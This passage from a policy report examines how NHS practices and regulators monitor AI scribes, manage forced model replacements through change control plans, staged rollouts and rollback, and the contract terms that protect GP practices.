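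The best way to tell the explanations apart is to check signed notes independently. If auditors find 20 drafts with added advice, they can see how many GPs removed it before signing. They would then have to ask the other GPs whether they had agreed with the advice, and so adopted a new function, or missed it, and so stopped acting as a safeguard.

*Beyond Time Saved* proposes a lighter check, in which clinicians write their own brief version of about one note in 20 before they read the draft. Writing first keeps the draft from influencing what they remember. This works well for finding regular omissions, but a GP with 100 consultations a week would write only five such notes, and would need about 100 weeks to come across an output that occurs once in 500 notes. The check may also keep clinicians in practice at writing notes, in line with the recommendation in *Large language models require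 a new form of oversight* that professionals regularly do important tasks without AI.

### What NHS organisations have to monitor

NHS England tells organisations that adopt scribes to collect and analyse their own monitoring data, separately from the manufacturer's. Its guidance asks them to:

- audit clinical notes regularly, and review incident reports and system performance
- set up ways to report errors, and monitor how staff use the product
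- compare the performance they observe with the performance the supplier reports
- review changes in functionality to decide whether they alter the product's regulatory status
- check that the product works for people with different accents, and whether any patients avoid care because they object to it

A practice can compare notes with transcripts by itself, but it needs the vendor to say which model and prompt produced each note. Its error rate may differ from the vendor's because the two define errors differently. If the vendor counts only invented facts, it could honestly report 0.2% while the practice, which also counts sound but unrequested advice, finds 1%. They should agree on definitions before they compare results.

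NHS England does not say how many notes to audit, and *Who audits the AI scribe?* (Fairweather, 2026) notes that nobody has specified the number, the frequency, the reference to check against or an acceptable error rate. Traditional audits of five to ten records per clinician mostly check whether an entry has the right parts, such as a date and a plan, so a finding invented by the scribe would pass. The samples are also too small. Ten notes have a 40% chance of including an output that appears in 5% of notes, and a 2% chance of including one that appears in 0.2%. NHS England has drafted 15 core measures for suppliers, including hallucination and omission rates, and plans to publish guidance on evaluation and monitoring during 2026 and 2027.

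When something goes wrong, NHS organisations should report it through their local incident system, which feeds the national Learn from Patient Safety Events service. If the scribe is a medical device, they should also use the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. A GP who deletes an odd line from a draft may not think of it as an incident, so few reports of new functions are likely to come through either route.

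In *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) also reports signs that systems for recognising and reporting AI-related incidents are not yet mature enough to give confidence that anyone is identifying new risks. It found that national work on scribes had focused more on efficiency than on safety. HSSIB announced an investigation on 6 August 2026, according to *AVT* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mills & Reeve. The investigation will examine how scribes have harmed or could harm patients, what risks they pose, and who local and national bodies think is accountable for their safety.

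Mills & Reeve expect the investigation to concern scribes that are not medical devices, but HSSIB has not announced such a limit. HSSIB says it will focus on acute hospital care for adults, so the findings may not apply directly to GP practices like Larkspur's customers. It expects to publish its report in summer 2027 and is meanwhile inviting patients, families and staff to describe their experiences.

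## Deciding which changes may go ahead, and reversing them

Larkspur's vendor can learn from tests and audits how a new version behaves, but someone still has to decide whether to release it and how to reverse the release if it goes wrong. In the United States, a medical device manufacturer can settle part of that decision with the regulator in advance.

### What a change control plan contains

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) describes the changes a manufacturer expects to make to a device and how it will check each one. The regulator reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without applying again. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an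 impact assessment. The limits a new version must meet belong in the protocol.

Suppose Larkspur's vendor decides to sell a version that openly suggests diagnoses, registers it as a device, and wants to be able to reword its system prompt occasionally. The vendor's plan might contain these entries.

| Part of the plan | Larkspur's entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | The wording of the system prompt, to alter the length or layout of notes |
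| Validation method | Run the 400 test cases ten times on the old and new versions; clinicians read every case that changed |
| Acceptance limits | Treatment advice in no more than 0.5 percentage points more notes than in the original version; no group of cases more than one point worse |
| Impact assessment | Shorter notes are quicker to read but may leave out a normal finding that matters, so the tests also count omissions |

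The first entry has to be narrow because the FDA asks for "specific, planned device modifications". An entry such as "improvements to the notes" would cover nearly everything the vendor might do. The third entry compares each version with the original so that small changes cannot add up unnoticed.

The FDA's format suits a manufacturer that trains its own model, because the protocol also covers how the manufacturer manages training data and retrains. Larkspur's vendor rents its model and controls neither the training data nor the retraining. The FDA's discussion paper *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) acknowledged that the companies building applications usually don't develop the underlying models. But the six example scenarios in the PCCP guidance concern products such as ventilator and skin-lesion software, and none involves a product that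 writes text.

In the United States, these plans have legal force under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which requires no new application for a change that is consistent with an authorised plan. The FDA's guidance only explains how the agency applies this. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the version reissued in August 2025, which covers all three of the FDA's main routes to market and sets out when a change still needs a new submission.

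### UpDoc

One example of such a plan is the one for UpDoc, an app with a conversational interface for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, the company announced its clearance on 25 June 2026 and called UpDoc the first software device with a patient-facing language model. The clearance letter from the FDA (2025) is dated 23 December 2025. The letter and the agency's decision summary describe a "Conversation Service" that runs alongside a separate "Clinical Service", but neither document mentions a language model.

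A clinician first enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target and the rules for adjusting the dose into UpDoc. The patient then reports readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by typing, chatting or speaking. UpDoc calculates the next dose from the clinician's rules, and by default it cannot change the dose by more than 20% at a time. If the patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan does not cover, UpDoc locks and tells them to seek medical attention.

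The company used the 510(k) route, which requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, in this case an insulin calculator called d-Nav. It submitted tests of the software, its security and its usability, but did not have to run a clinical trial. The consultancy Innolitics points out in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* that the conversational agent did not require UpDoc to use De Novo, the route for new kinds of device.

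FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* refers to six categories of permitted change but lists five, which is also the number in the company's own summary:

- default settings and clinical definitions, such as which symptoms count as signs of low blood sugar
- the list of insulin products
- extra dosing features, such as support for counting carbohydrates
- the interface, including new languages
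- new ways of entering the same data

Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose. The updated software must pass 100% of its automated tests, and imported readings must match manually entered ones exactly. These requirements are realistic for a calculation, but a language model with random outputs would pass or fail a 100% rule partly by luck.

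Replacing the conversational model is not on the list. If a provider retired that model, the company would have to assess whether the replacement could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and apply again if so. Selling the changed device without a required application would break the law.

Because of the separation, a new conversational model cannot rewrite the dosing formula or raise the maximum dose, but it can still put wrong numbers into the formula. Suppose a patient says "one fifteen" on three mornings and the model records 150 each time. The true average of 115 is within a target range of 80–130, but the recorded average is above it, so the software correctly follows its rules and raises a dose of 20 units to as much as 24. The 20% limit keeps one such error small, although the same mishearing could raise the dose again at the next adjustment. Similarly, the lock cannot respond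 to "I feel a bit shaky" if the model never logs a symptom. The FDA's documents do not include figures for how often the model records something wrongly.

Another weakness of the plan is that it treats adding Spanish or Mandarin as an interface change. That is reasonable for buttons and labels, but in a conversation the language also affects how reliably the model interprets what the patient reports.

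Larkspur's vendor can't fully copy this design, because its product is the text the model writes. The vendor could still use fixed code for actions, so that nothing the model writes can send a prescription without a GP's signature.

### The rules in Great Britain and the EU

In Great Britain, the MHRA supports PCCPs and follows international principles on them, but the UK device regulations of 2002 do not yet provide for them. The agency describes its own guidance as high-level and not yet put into practice. A manufacturer therefore has to judge whether each change is "significant" and needs reassessment, and no formal guidance defines "significant" for AI.

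In the EU, some older devices are still on sale under certificates or declarations from before the Medical Device Regulation applied. They lose that concession if the manufacturer makes what the regulation calls a "significant change" to their design or intended purpose. This rule matters little for scribes, since adding a language model to such an old product would probably be a significant change in itself. For a newly certified Class IIa scribe, the manufacturer must tell its notified body, the EU counterpart of a British approved body, about planned substantial changes to its quality system or its range of devices. The notified body then decides whether further audits are needed. For the highest-risk devices, the notified body must approve any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use.

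The EU's AI Act comes closer to the American approach. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, the Act explicitly excludes changes the provider specified in advance.

### The NHS Safe Summarisation workshop

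On 11 February 2026 the MHRA held a workshop on change control and post-market surveillance, separate from its workshop on intended purpose. One of the three products discussed was NHS Safe Summarisation, which uses a language model to write structured summaries of patients' records for clinicians. The table gives the views of the participants, who came from industry, the NHS, regulators and universities. These views are not MHRA policy.

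| Change | What delegates thought |
|---|---|
| Refining a prompt or making a small change to the workflow | Probably suitable for a plan, if documented and within set performance limits |
| Giving the model extra trusted documents | Potentially a valuable improvement, but needs structured evaluation |
| Moving to a new version of the foundation model | Higher risk, and outside a plan in most cases |
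| Reducing human oversight | More likely to be significant, though unclear how to classify |
| Extending use from adults to children | Probably significant, so needs reassessment |
| Changing the intended purpose or raising the risk class | Outside any plan |
| Making a change that nobody can adequately monitor | Not eligible for a plan |

Delegates agreed strongly that a plan should track accumulated change and state how much total change requires reassessment, but they did not settle on a threshold. Forced model replacements make this tracking harder. Once a provider retires the model behind the original Larkspur, the vendor can compare later versions only with the notes it saved, because it can no longer run the original on new test cases.

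The low rating for prompt changes depends heavily on the condition attached to it. One line added to a prompt can turn a summary into a diagnosis, and the delegates said that the size of a technical change does not determine its significance. A vendor that treated prompt edits as harmless because they are short would therefore be misreading the delegates.

However, reassessment may delay updates that patients need. The MHRA acknowledges that even limited changes may trigger reassessment under current rules, and that this could slow improvements or make it harder to maintain performance. One example is DeepX AI's tool for assessing suspicious skin lesions, another product at the workshop. UK datasets contain few images of darker skin, and a model trained mainly on lighter skin may perform worse for other patients. If retraining to correct this required a full reassessment each time, the patients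 the tool served worst would have to wait longer for it to improve. Delegates supported, in principle, plans that allow such retraining within set limits. Some also thought that most changes need regulatory oversight, while others wanted a lighter response even to some significant ones.

A new model version can bring out new functions, and the vendor often cannot refuse it, so both concerns apply. If a provider gives 60 days' notice and reassessment takes longer, the vendor of a regulated scribe must either switch the scribe off or run a model that nobody has assessed. Plans that exclude model replacements would not cover the most predictable change in the product's life. It might be better to agree the tests, limits and rollback procedure in advance, and have the regulator or approved body check the results before release.

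### A forced replacement, day by day

In its ordinary form as a summariser, Larkspur has no regulator to agree a plan with, but its vendor can follow the same steps. Suppose the provider announces that it will retire the model in 60 days. As before, the practices produce 10,000 notes a week.

On the first day the vendor tells the practices about the change and stops all other changes to the product, so that any difference it finds comes from the new model. It then runs the old model on the whole regression set and saves the results, because it will not be able to run that model later. The new model adds advice to 5% of everyday notes, compared with 0.2% for the old one. The vendor rewrites the system prompt, tightens the output filter and tests again, and by day 25 the new version meets its limits.

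A vendor with doubtful results can normally keep the old version, but at the day 25 decision the vendor knows that the old version will stop on day 60. Everyone involved therefore has a reason to see a borderline result as good enough. To guard against this, the vendor should fix its limits before it sees any results and give its clinical safety officer the authority to refuse the release. It also needs an alternative to releasing the new version, such as a second model it has already tested or a mode that supplies only the transcript.

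The vendor releases the new version in stages, to practices producing 5% of notes on day 28, 25% on day 35 and all of them on day 42. Suppose the true rate of added advice is still 1%, because some GPs use saved prompts that the vendor never tested. An immediate full release would put unwanted advice into about 100 notes in the first week, compared with about five at the 5% stage. With the automatic detector described earlier, clinicians would read nine or ten flagged notes that week and confirm four or five cases, compared with about one confirmed case at the old rate. If the vendor pauses the release at four or more confirmed cases, it has roughly a 66% chance of stopping at this stage. The next stage would produce about 22 confirmed cases a week instead of the usual four or five, so the vendor would be unlikely to miss the problem. The first practices should include some that rely heavily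 on saved prompts, or the early stages will look safer than the full release.

In this case the first week passes without an alarm. On day 39 clinicians trace a cluster of cases to the saved prompt "end with anything worth noting", and the vendor returns the affected practices to the old model the same day. It also has to restore the old system prompt and filter, because it tuned the new ones for the new model. The vendor then blocks the saved prompt and tests similar ones. It restarts the 25% stage on day 46 and reaches all practices on day 53. The delay cuts the time for a further rollback from 18 days to seven.

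Returning to the old model does not correct notes that GPs have already signed, or undo the effects of medication that patients have already taken. By day 39, the new version has written about 1,900 notes, of which around 19 contain advice that nobody gave. If each note carries a version number, the vendor can list all 1,900 and screen them. Otherwise, the practices have to search everything written since day 28.

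GPs need to know about the change before they read the first new draft. A notice of "performance improvements" would not tell them what to look for. It would be more useful to tell them that Larkspur has a new language model, that in tests it sometimes added suggestions about side effects, that saved prompts may behave differently, and how to report a line in the draft that nobody said. UpDoc's plan includes summaries of changes for clinicians and patients, with guided tours of major layout changes. Workshop delegates asked the MHRA to clarify which changes should trigger an automatic notice and which a manufacturer can announce more passively. For a scribe, any change of model should trigger an automatic notice, because the GP who reads the draft is the main safeguard.

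### When there is nothing to go back to

From day 60, the vendor can no longer return to the old model. *Total product lifecycle regulatory considerations and recommendations for generative AI-enabled medical devices* (Armoundas and Singh, 2026) lists reverting to the previous version among the safeguards that high-risk functions need. This is possible only if the manufacturer still has that version. A vendor that hosts its own model, or one with downloadable weights, can keep the old version for as long as it pays for the servers. A vendor that rents access to a model loses the old version on its retirement date, and a problem that appears once in several thousand notes may well be found only after that.

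The workshop delegates named two other fallbacks for a product, a different AI version or no AI at all. Keeping a different version ready means running the regression set on a second model at every release and paying for those tests, though that version may never be used.

Working without the scribe is a fallback that becomes harder to use the longer a practice has had one. Suppose Larkspur saves each GP an hour a day and the practice has filled that hour with six more ten-minute appointments. If Larkspur stops, the practice has to cancel those appointments or ask its GPs to write notes in the evening. It may have let its typists go, and some newer doctors may never have written a full day's notes themselves. Delegates warned that going back to working without AI may be burdensome or unrealistic for reasons like these. A practice could test the fallback by running one ordinary session a month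 without the scribe. If that session regularly overruns, the practice can't rely on the fallback at its normal workload and should plan for fewer appointments during an outage.

### What to put in the contract

A GP practice does not control the model, the prompt or the release date, so it has to secure most of these protections when it buys the product.

| Term | What the vendor agrees to |
|---|---|
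| Purpose | State what each function is for, and say at once if an update or a regulator's decision changes the product's legal status |
| Versions | Record the model, prompt and filter versions for every note |
| Planned changes | Give a fixed period of notice, and pass on a provider's retirement notice within a few days |
| Test results | Share old and new rates of errors and out-of-scope outputs, using agreed definitions |
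| New functions | Keep them off until the practice turns them on |
| Saved prompts | Test the practice's most-used prompts before a model change, or let the practice do so |
| Rollback | Keep the old version available for a set period after release, and state who can order a return to it |
| Fallback | Provide a tested alternative or a transcript-only mode |
| Faults | Report them promptly and help find the affected notes |
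| Exit | Let the practice leave without penalty if the product's function changes |

Some of these promises depend on the model provider. If the provider gives 60 days' notice before retiring a model, the vendor can't honestly guarantee its customers 90 days' notice. A buyer should ask for the provider's terms and check that they allow the vendor to keep its promises. The vendor can also roll back to the old model only while the provider still offers it, so the contract should require the vendor to finish its release some weeks before the old model is retired.

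The practice also has duties, such as keeping a list of its templates, reporting odd outputs and maintaining a way to work without the scribe. Armoundas and Singh recommend separate plans for changes to the product and changes in how people use it. The vendor can write the first, but only the practice knows when 30 of its GPs have adopted the same prompt. A single practice has little power to negotiate these terms with a large vendor, so they would work better in a national or regional purchasing agreement.

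### Products that are not devices

The contract matters most for a scribe that only summarises, because the device regulations don't require its vendor to monitor it after sale, and no approved body or regulator reviews its changes. Yet such a scribe can run on the same model as a regulated one, and that model can be replaced in both products on the same day.

In England, two NHS clinical safety standards fill part of this gap. DCB0129 applies to suppliers of health IT and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it, whether or not the product is a medical device. Both groups must have a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log, and make a written case that the product is safe enough. They must also review reported safety concerns and reconsider the risks when the product changes. For Larkspur's forced replacement, the vendor would therefore have to update its safety case before release, and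 the practices would have to update theirs.

These standards require a process, and the people running the product judge the result themselves. The standards set no limit on how often a summariser may give advice, and no outside body has to approve the safety case before release. They also depend on the vendor telling the practice that something has changed. Even for regulated products, it can be unclear who is responsible. Workshop delegates noted that the NHS standards place strong duties on the organisation using a product, while device law has a different emphasis, so it is uncertain who should keep the service running when a product fails.

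The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, whose report the MHRA published on 10 September 2026, proposed wider regulatory changes. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* gives the fullest account of them for this purpose. The Commission wants the MHRA to create clear mechanisms for managing and authorising product changes in advance, which would firmly establish PCCPs or something like them in British law. It also proposes fines for manufacturers that break the rules, and a staged route to market in which healthcare providers that are ready for AI use a product under extra controls while evidence accumulates.

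Most of this would help with regulated devices but not with Larkspur. Two proposals could affect it. The first is to update the definition of a medical device to make it clearer when software is regulated. Depending on the wording, this might bring some summarisers under the rules or confirm that they fall outside them. The second is that contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers should set out both sides' risk controls and commitments, so that frontline staff are not left "carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". This could work for any scribe, but buyers would have to insist on it for products that are not devices.

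On 6 October 2026 the government accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations and set out first steps for each, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Acceptance does not by itself change the device regulations. The MHRA also opened applications that day for a third phase of its AI Airlock programme. This phase will concentrate on monitoring medical devices that use AI once they are on sale, and managing them safely for as long as they are in use, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). Scribes that only summarise do not count as medical devices of this kind.
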